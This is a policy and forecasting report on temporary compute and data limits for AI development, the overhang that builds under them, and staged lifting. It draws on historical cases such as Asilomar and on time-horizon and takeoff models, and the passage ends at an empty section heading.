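# Gradually lifting compute and data limits on AI development: effects on capability and safety

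## What compute and data limits restrict, and what it means to lift them

A compute limit is a binding cap on the computing power that developers may use to build artificial intelligence (AI). A data limit is a similar cap on the text, images and other material from which AI models learn. Most supporters want these limits to be temporary, holding development back until safety research and public institutions catch up. How a limit ends therefore matters, and some critics argue that ending it badly could leave the world in more danger than never imposing it.

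In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that examined their letter, called "pacing" vague and observed that it could cover many policies. Those policies restrict different things, and the immediate effect of lifting a limit depends heavily on what it restricted.

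### Compute, data and algorithms

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, distinguishes two senses of "compute": the hardware, and the amount of calculation a task uses. Engineers measure the second in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). The article compares the compute a task uses to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Analysts often count hardware in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip.

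A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts its training data well. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's error to its number of parameters, the quantity of data and the training compute. Error falls as all three rise together. Each compute budget has a best ratio of data to parameters, so a developer with plenty of chips but little good data gets less benefit from the chips. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. A limit in FLOP therefore only loosely limits what a model can do.

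Algorithms, the remaining ingredient, include the design of the model and the methods of training it. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute yields, and effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer quadruples its compute in a year when better methods triple its efficiency, its effective compute rises twelvefold. Tripling is realistic. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year, which means that a fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time.

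### What developers use compute for

AI companies spend compute on making models more capable, on safety research, and on running finished models for customers, which is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can use more over its lifetime than training the model did. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 compute use at roughly half for research and training and half for inference.

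The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of research and development (R&D) compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at 9.6% for OpenAI and, among Chinese companies, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the final run was a minority of the spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size and business model.

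Safety research is harder to separate out. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that some safety work needs a lot of compute, either to study models in advance or to monitor them while they run. It also predicts that most research will mix safety and capability work, which an outside regulator would struggle to sort.

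### Kinds of limit

The most familiar compute limit caps the size of a single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP it estimates for DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model. On Denain and Wu's figures, though, most research spending falls outside the final run, and such a cap restricts only those experiments that exceed it. The cap's effect also depends on what counts as part of the run. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final round of pre-training, the long first phase on general data, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A budget for all the compute an organisation uses in a given period would cover more. Barnett gives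 the example of 10²¹ FLOP a month.

A second approach restricts chips. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025. This also limits the size of training runs. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²². Real training runs at perhaps 15% to 35% of full speed, by Denain and Wu's assumptions, so reaching 10²⁴ would take between six and thirteen years. Limits on chips and limits on training runs still restrict different research. Barnett notes that methods for spreading a calculation over many chips may take few operations to develop but require a great many chips to test. A rule that applied only to chip ownership would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use and rent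 the rest from cloud companies.

Governments could instead restrict chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, of which two include caps on chip production and three include export controls on AI chips. Restricting production is feasible for now because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. But production caps are poorly targeted. Epoch AI estimates the world's AI hardware at around 20 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI used about 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, so a cap would mostly affect other users.

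Some limits restrict how companies divide their compute without capping the total. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could be required to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability work. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause. The Institute for Progress favours a related approach, which moves resources from the riskiest automated research to applications and safety once that research crosses a danger threshold. It contrasts this with a ban on data centres, which would also stop harmless uses.

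Limiting capability research to a fixed share of compute cuts it once, then lets it grow with the total. If a company lowers that share from 50% to 5% while its total compute grows 4x a year, capability research would return to its old scale after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that spillover from safety work would add as much as another 5% of compute to capability research, which would shorten the delay to about 14 months.

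In these proposals, data limits mainly support compute limits. A company that must spend most of its compute on customers could get around that rule by paying another firm to generate training data, or by training on records of its customers' conversations, so the AI Futures Project would bar both. Scarcity can have a similar effect without any rule. Researchers cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* expect developers to exhaust the stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Beyond compute and data, Scher and colleagues would restrict some research into algorithms, since better methods could otherwise keep raising capability under the ban.

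### Limits and thresholds

Many laws and bills mention FLOP without limiting how much compute developers may use. A regulatory threshold is an amount of compute above which a developer takes on duties, such as reporting, testing or monitoring incidents. A developer that performs these duties may exceed the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act contains such a threshold, as did President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked.

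Some schemes combine thresholds and limits. Quartz (2026) reported on a framework in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked Congress to require independent safety tests for models above 10²⁵ FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. That is a threshold, but the government could also block or delay a deployment that posed catastrophic risks, which would amount to a prohibition on that model. Scher and colleagues use the word "threshold" for both kinds of rule. Their "Strict Threshold", at 10²⁴ FLOP, is a limit, while their "Monitored Threshold", at 10²² FLOP, marks the start of a zone in which developers need approval.

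Lifting a limit on compute can release more of it than repealing a threshold. A threshold leaves developers free to use the compute they have, while the amount a limit holds back can grow for as long as the limit is in force.

### Overhang, lifting and the safety margin

The overhang is the gap between what developers could do with the resources at hand and what a limit allows. *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis by the research group AI Impacts, suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute.

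The size of the overhang that builds up under a limit, and how soon developers could use it, depend on the kind of limit. Under a cap on training runs or on the share of compute given to certain work, companies already have the chips and could quickly reassign them from other work. A cap on chip production leaves no spare chips, so growth after the cap has to wait for factories. Data and methods can also accumulate. The AI Futures Project warns that companies in a pause might stockpile training data for later. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines a US–China deal, proposed by the AI Futures Project, that would halt software progress while chips multiply. It finds that two overhangs would grow together, one of hardware, reaching about a hundredfold after three years, and one of known but forbidden software techniques. Forethought leans towards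 holding hardware constant at first and letting software advance slowly.

A limit may expire on a set date or end when a stated condition is met. A government may also repeal it out of fear of a foreign rival, a court may strike it down, or developers may find a way around it. AI Impacts argues that overhang, the capacity left unused under a limit, matters only when the limit ends suddenly, because nobody can use that capacity while the limit is stable and can't be evaded. It advises policymakers to plan for what happens after a limit ends, perhaps by raising the limit gradually. Staged lifting means raising a limit in steps, either on set dates or when stated conditions are met.

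The condition for raising a limit usually concerns safety. An aligned AI system reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. The safety margin is how far existing safety measures exceed what the most capable permitted system requires. Safety research widens this margin, while each rise in the limit narrows it because more capable systems require more safety measures. The margin is negative if existing measures fall short of what the permitted systems require. A staged plan with safety conditions would allow the next step only while the margin stays positive.

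### A worked example

In an illustrative case, available compute and usage both start at 1. Available compute grows 4x a year, while a limit holds usage at 1 for two years. The overhang is then 16x, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute recently grew at a similar rate, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, a factor of 17.

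At the two-year mark, the government can lift the limit all at once, raise it 16x a year (doubling every three months), or raise it 8x a year (doubling every four months). Available compute doubles every six months.

| Time from start | Available compute | Usage, limit lifted at once | Usage, limit raised 16x a year | Usage, limit raised 8x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2, before lifting | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
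| Year 2, after lifting | 16 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 3 | 64 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| Year 4 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| Year 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Year 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Each year the gap shrinks by a factor equal to the limit's growth divided by the growth in available compute, so closing it takes log(gap) ÷ log(limit growth ÷ available growth) years. If available compute grows 4x a year, a limit that rises 16x a year would close a 16x gap in two years, and one that rises 8x a year would close it in four. A limit that rises 5x a year would take more than twelve years, and one that rises 4x a year would leave developers two years behind permanently.

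Usage therefore has to grow faster than 4x a year on every path that catches up, until the gap closes. Staging spreads that growth over a longer period. It also means more time at lower levels of compute and less at higher ones. With no limit, usage would take four years to go from 1 to 256, while on the 16x path it stays at 1 for two years and then covers the same range in two. A staged plan can also be abandoned partway through. If a new government scrapped the 8x schedule at the end of year 3, an eightfold jump would still remain.

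The example probably overstates the overhang, because it assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate under the limit. AI Impacts notes that better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, and a limit would weaken that loop. Companies would still buy some chips to meet demand for inference.

The table only tracks compute, which is an input, so it cannot show whether a temporary limit does any good. That depends on three questions. The first is how long the limit delays capability. In the table it delays compute growth by two years, but it delays capability by less if algorithms improve in the meantime. The second is how abruptly capability rises when the limit is lifted. Researchers disagree about this. A sixteenfold rise in compute use might produce an equally abrupt rise in capability, or the rise might be more gradual if developers first have to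 learn from models of intermediate size. The third is whether safety benefits from the delay. AI Impacts expects a month of safety work to be more useful late in development, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like, but catch-up growth shortens this late period.

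## Whether lifting a limit causes a jump in capability: the arguments and past cases

The best-known objection to a temporary limit is that lifting it makes capability rise too quickly for safety work to keep pace. While the limit holds, chips improve and researchers keep finding better methods. When it ends, developers can train models far larger than any before, and capability jumps. Safety researchers, who have had only older models to study, then get little time with each new level of capability before the next one arrives. If this is right, a pause slows progress while AI is fairly harmless, at the expense of faster progress as it becomes dangerous.

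### Origins of the argument

The idea of an overhang predates proposals to limit compute. In 2010 Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a conference talk about a "software-limited singularity", a runaway improvement in machine intelligence that has to wait for the right program rather than for faster computers. They concluded, according to Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. Computers get cheaper while programmers search, so a late breakthrough would have more hardware to run on.

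Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called this surplus a "computing overhang". Once someone wrote human-level software, copies could spread across the existing machines until AIs outnumbered people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software comes first and powerful AI stays rare for a time because it costs so much to run. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged that faster hardware progress would probably do harm, partly because a larger overhang would speed up an intelligence explosion. People would have less time to respond, and small projects with less concern for safety would have a better chance of winning the race.

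In these early versions, the surplus comes from slow progress in software, and the danger is running many copies of a finished system. The present argument is mostly about training larger models, but the older worry still applies to a limit that covers only training. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang*, the AI Impacts analysis, pointed out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. A model three times larger takes three times the compute to run but roughly nine times the compute to train, because it also needs more data. The hardware used to train a larger model can therefore run more copies of that model.

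In a February 2023 post, reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman favoured reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, partly because a smaller compute overhang would slow the later transition to more powerful systems. That reasoning depends on hardware staying scarce, but by early 2024 Altman was trying to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. A critic attacked these plans in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, and later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

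### The case against a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That September, in an online debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make catastrophe more likely.

Belrose argues that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they need to watch it fail, correct it and try again. When each AI system is only a little more capable than the last, developers can use well-tested older systems to help align the new one. A sudden jump would prevent this, and Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such jumps. She expects progress to be gradual unless someone interferes with it, and argues that most pause proposals would disrupt it because they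 stop software work but not chip research.

Belrose estimates the overhang from chip prices. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year pause. If governments ended the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately. Belrose concedes that lifting the pause gradually would help, but she argues that it would not be enough, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubts that governments would keep to a careful schedule, since pressure to end the pause would mount as countries outside it caught up.

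These figures make a weak case against the pause in the open letter. At Belrose's rate, six months of falling prices would add only about 15% to the compute a dollar buys. But her calculation leaves out spending. If available compute grew fourfold a year, as in the earlier example, it would double during a six-month pause and grow 16-fold during a two-year pause, a gain Belrose expects to take ten years. The size of the overhang therefore depends mainly on whether companies keep buying chips that they may not fully use. Belrose also cites diminishing returns to training compute as a reason to expect gradual progress, and they would also make the jump after a pause smaller.

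Her point about gradual lifting is correct for any schedule that returns to the old trend, as the same example showed. A limit that rose only at the normal rate would avoid the faster growth, but a government would have to maintain it indefinitely, against the political pressure that Belrose describes.

In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one critic defended a pause as a stop-gap that would give governments time to agree on stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that supporters could not assume the regulation would follow, and asked whether a pause without it would be worse than nothing. They disagree largely about how the pause would end. If lasting rules replaced it, developers would never get to use the whole overhang at once.

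Bostrom still warned of overhang in a 2026 working paper on the best time to build superintelligence, listing it among more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. He includes algorithms as well as hardware in the overhang, and adds that society would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In his most extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous models, which would put them beyond any government's control. He also lists the opposite failure, in which a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban.

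### Resuming at the old rate or catching up

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote *Cruxes for overhang* for AI Impacts in 2023, thinks that people who reject a slowdown because of overhang claim far too much. In his view the danger depends on four considerations:

- whether developers can catch up with the old trend after a pause, or can only resume at the old rate
- whether the limit ends suddenly or gradually
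- how far progress in AI speeds up further progress in AI
- how much worse it is for progress to come late and fast than to come steadily

He offers two simplified models for the first of these. In one, capability starts growing again at its old rate after the pause, so a two-year pause means every later system arrives two years late. In the other, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and developers return to it as soon as the pause ends.

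The two models give very different delays. Suppose a two-year pause begins today, and a dangerous system would otherwise arrive in three years. If progress resumes at the old rate, the system arrives in five years. If developers catch up, it still arrives in three. If the system was instead only one year away and developers catch up, it arrives at the end of year two, one year late and during a jump in capability.

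One formula covers both models and the cases between them. Capability at time t after the pause is C(t − (1 − r)p), where C(t) is the capability developers would have reached by time t without a pause, p is the length of the pause, and r is the share of lost progress they recover at once. When r is 0, progress resumes at the old rate, and when r is 1, developers catch up completely. If r is one half, a two-year pause ends in a jump worth one year of progress and leaves a lasting delay of one year. The jump and the lasting delay always add up to the length of the pause, so for a pause of a given length, a larger jump means a shorter lasting delay.

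Lifting a limit gradually matters most when developers can catch up to where they would have been without it. A limit that rises in steps makes them stop at intermediate levels, where safety researchers can study the new models before larger ones arrive. If developers can only resume scaling at the old rate, there is no jump to spread out, and a slow schedule only adds to the delay. Stein-Perlman suggests a lasting requirement to test models for safety as an alternative to a rising limit.

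He places the truth somewhere between the two models and does not claim to know where. If a model the size of GPT-4 would have been much weaker than GPT-4 had it been trained in 2018, compute alone does not let developers catch up. Practice matters too, so a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better for a developer that completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Lifting the limit in stages would slow the catch-up, but it might also make it more complete, because developers would get that practice.

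A full catch-up is also less likely because AI progress helps produce further progress. AI tools speed up research, products generate useful data, and successful companies attract talented staff, but these effects would all be weaker after a pause. Alarming new capabilities can have the opposite effect by making companies and governments more cautious, though Stein-Perlman expects AI progress to speed up further progress overall. A rule that stopped only the release of models would preserve more of these advantages, because developers could keep learning from training.

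His last consideration is the harm from a jump. Steady progress gives governments, auditors and standard-setters time to adjust, and gives safety researchers longer with the strongest models. The case for steady progress would be weaker if most useful safety work could be done on older models. Belrose denies that it could, so in her view a pause is worse both for institutions that need time to adjust and for safety research.

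### How quickly developers could use the released compute

A jump also requires hardware that is ready to use. Epoch AI used mid-2025 figures to estimate how long a company has to wait for compute at different levels of investment.

| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
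| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory from scratch | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. Much of that time is spent waiting for equipment made by other companies. The machines for upgrading a chip factory, for instance, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing them and bringing production up to standard takes longer still.

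Companies would face none of these delays after a cap on training runs, or after the US–China deal that Forethought examined, because they would already have the chips. After a ban on building data centres, a typical new one would take one or two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimates. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a moratorium on such construction. Leicht opposes it in *Press Play To Continue* and expects such a ban to crash the AI market and pause the progress that depends on it. After a cap on chip production, a large expansion would take at least two years, and longer if it needed new factories. Delays like these would make the return to trend gradual even without an official schedule.

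Companies could shorten the wait for new data centres if they knew in advance when a limit would end. They could apply for permits before they had the money to build, and construction is sometimes very fast. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Chip designs could also improve during a construction ban, so the first new data centres might be more powerful than those originally planned.

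Investors might also slow the growth in compute after a limit is lifted. Epoch AI expects them to pay for increases of about tenfold at a time and to check the returns before paying for more, because a thousandfold increase would be ruinous if it failed. Developers have a technical reason to scale up in steps too, since they want to know how well a method works with more compute before they commit to a much larger run. But investors' caution would do little to slow a company that has already paid for chips that are sitting idle.

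### What happened with other technologies

If pauses usually cause jumps, other technologies should provide examples. Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs for such examples in writing *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023). The graphs came from two collections, one with 135 entries that mostly track cost and production, and the other with 21 case studies of technological performance. He looked for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. For a case to count as overhang, the pause also had to come from outside the technology, such as from a war or a law, and the later growth had to come from inputs that had improved during the pause. He separately considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised.

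Heninger's closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not readily get them until after 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years after the first jet-powered record but still fell slightly short of the old trend, and another pause followed. Few people put serious money into the record, and Heninger suspects that someone would have built a jet car sooner if it had mattered more.

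Progress in optical cables fits the pattern better on a graph, since it paused and then fully returned to trend, but the pause came from within the technology. Engineers needed three separate advances at once to reach the fourth generation of cables, while most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. Heninger also considered a banned technology, alcohol under US Prohibition from 1920 to 1933. He found no reliable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

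He concluded that there were no good examples of overhang in other technologies, and that AI would more likely progress at its old rate or more slowly after a ban. He suggested several reasons. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely, and the coalition that wins a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban comes up for renewal. He cited a study by Zach Freitas-Groff, which found that about 40% of policies that narrowly passed in US state referendums were still in force a century later. Bans also drive away investors and skilled workers, who may be slow to return. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its key input, that input improves more slowly during the ban.

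That last reason matters for AI. Jet engines could improve without record-breaking cars, which account for almost none of the demand for them. But AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a strict ban on AI would weaken chip development. A limit only on training would reduce demand less, because companies would still need chips to serve customers. One reader of Heninger's study made the related objection that many technologies advance only through research on the technology itself, which stops in a pause, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which could keep getting cheaper.

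Heninger's search is also weaker evidence about AI than the number of graphs suggests. A technology can only show overhang if something external stops its progress, its inputs keep improving, and the restriction then ends. Very few of his cases met all three conditions. The study is good evidence against treating a jump as the normal result of a pause, but it cannot show that a jump is unlikely when large numbers of usable chips are already available.

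Commenters on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed a more worrying case, the Washington Naval Conference of the 1920s, which led to limits on battleships that lasted until 1936. While the limits were in force, countries improved their aircraft, and some evaded the limits through loopholes or by misreporting the weight of their ships. According to figures one commenter cited, the US Navy's tonnage then grew more than fivefold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger found an apparent overhang for the United States, possibly one for Italy, and none for the other great powers. He also found that the data were very unreliable, with some figures wrong by about a factor of ten. The United States would in any case have built many ships once it was at war. The treaty is still a useful comparison for a limit that collapses because of rivalry between states, since rival governments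 have every reason to use whatever they can build.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

The rules for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, are a closer model for staged lifting. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in experiments it feared might be hazardous. The academy had no power to enforce the pause, but scientists observed it. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under strict precautions, but that some experiments should remain off limits.

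The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much US biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (a sealed facility for the most dangerous work). They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on host organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed higher levels of both.

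The NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence came in. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* bacteria in common use, into an epidemic pathogen. Revised guidelines at the end of 1978 lowered the containment requirements for many experiments and exempted others. NIH scientists also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. They reported in 1979 that the modified bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. In 1980 the NIH allowed most work with K-12 at the lowest level of containment. Regulators approved the first drug made with the technique, human insulin, in 1982. Heninger notes that the rules have remained stricter than they were before the 1974 halt.

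The case shows that a scientific community can stop, resume under tight rules and then loosen them in stages. It is weaker evidence about overhang, because the full halt lasted well under a year and no stock of idle equipment built up that could have suddenly multiplied the scale of experiments. Scientists could also test the main fear on mice in a sealed laboratory before they relaxed the rules for everyone. By contrast, a developer may have to train a much larger AI model to find out whether it is safe, which a compute limit forbids.

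## Forecasting models of AI progress under a compute limit

Historical cases are a poor guide to how long a compute limit would delay AI, or how much of the lost progress developers would recover afterwards. Forecasting models can estimate both, but the estimates depend on assumptions about what drives algorithmic progress. If better algorithms come mainly from experiments on large numbers of chips, a compute limit slows algorithmic progress as well as training. If AI systems increasingly do the research themselves, progress could continue or speed up on a fixed stock of chips.

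The models measure capability partly by time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They expected compute limits to slow this trend somewhat and AI's contribution to research to speed it up.

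### From compute growth to time horizons

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that if compute growth halves, growth in time horizons halves too. They were considering financial and physical constraints like those Epoch AI describes, but the reasoning also applies to a legal limit.

They start by assuming that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, here training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithms improve because developers run experiments. The equation for this comes from the economics of innovation:

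growth rate of A ∝ X^λ ÷ A^b

X is the compute developers use for experiments, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. The exponent b measures how much harder each improvement makes it to find the next one.

If experiment compute (X) grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times that rate. When algorithms improve faster than this, A^b outgrows X^λ and progress slows, and the reverse happens when they improve more slowly.

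The last step relies on two trends. OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizons of its models both grew at roughly constant rates between 2018 and 2025. In this model, that can only happen if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, the result is:

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth in R&D compute

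γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents larger training runs and λ/b represents better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI. The multiplier is then about 0.89, so time horizons should grow almost as fast as compute, which matches OpenAI's record.

The estimate of γ comes from two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, which isolates the effect of training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. This supports the rule only weakly, because most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks and the gains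 flattened somewhat for the largest models.

A much stronger assumption is that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. The equation includes neither human nor AI researchers, so the model rules out self-sustaining software progress, in which AI systems speed up progress by doing research. Its authors acknowledge this and say that their forecast holds only until such progress begins. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that check used the growth of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6x a year, and the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster.

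The rule describes the long run, so it suits a gradual slowdown better than a sudden freeze. Taken literally, it implies that time horizons stop growing as soon as compute does. In the underlying equation, developers can still run experiments on the chips they have during a freeze, so algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly. A one-off tenfold cut followed by normal growth sets compute back by about 20 months, as in the earlier example, and in this model it eventually delays capability by the same amount.

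### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those forecasts, compute keeps growing at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The researchers assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards.

The slowdown delays AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives about seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Milestones reached before 2028 have almost no delay. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after 2028, at the slower rate.

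If the benefit of extra compute declines as models grow, as the data weakly suggest, the projected delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. The delays therefore depend heavily on a curve fitted to two model families.

OpenAI's spending plans have grown a great deal since the September 2025 article, whose headline put the company's computing costs at $350 billion. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, puts the July figure at a reported $750 billion by 2030. The totals may not cover the same years or costs, but both July figures are more than double the original. If OpenAI had 2.4 times as much compute in 2030 as Whitfill and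 colleagues assumed, time horizons would be roughly twice as long by then under their rule. That gain would take seven to nine months at the old rate of progress, and longer at a slower one.

Forecasts of OpenAI's cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds its income, suggest that the company has also brought some spending forward. The Decoder published three successive forecasts, in which the figure for 2026 rose from about $8 billion to $17 billion and then $25 billion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) gives $45 billion for that year but only $40 billion for 2027, down from $57 billion in the last of the earlier forecasts. Cash burn is a poor measure of compute, however, because it also depends on revenue.

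Time horizons have also grown faster than the seven-month trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by other groups give about four months. In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons. Even at the old seven-month rate, time horizons would reach one month of work (about 167 hours) around 2028, before most of the projected slowdown. The four-year delay at 50% reliability now looks too long. The seven-year delay at 80% reliability is harder to judge, because 80% time horizons are shorter and therefore further from one month.

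The faster trend also raises doubts about the rule. Under strict proportionality, time horizons can only speed up if compute growth does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, which means it doubled about every six months, more slowly than time horizons have recently. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers all of OpenAI's compute, not just R&D. As a possible explanation, Kwa and colleagues had suggested that training models to act as agents might steepen the trend, perhaps only once.

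### A model in which AI does the research

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more elaborate model, in which AI takes over AI research in three stages. First, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, a milestone the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder. AI then improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. Finally, AI systems improve their successors without human help. The takeoff period runs from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

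In this model, better AI adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms and so better AI. Compute limits this loop. Even unlimited coding labour would raise research effort only about fifteenfold, because experiments would still need chips. Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, could matter more because it lets researchers learn more from the same compute. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can accelerate without extra compute. With one author's settings, this happens in 38% of simulations.

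The AI Futures Project warns that only some of its model's settings rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One author moved the model's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts earlier again.

With settings chosen by co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the model gives a rough estimate of what a compute freeze would do. Without a freeze, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039 and superintelligence follows more than five years later. If the freeze starts in 2029, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, about a year later than without a freeze, and superintelligence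 takes another four years, about three times as long. The later freeze delays the Automated Coder much less because developers have more compute by then and less progress left to make.

### Why a sudden cut needs a different calculation

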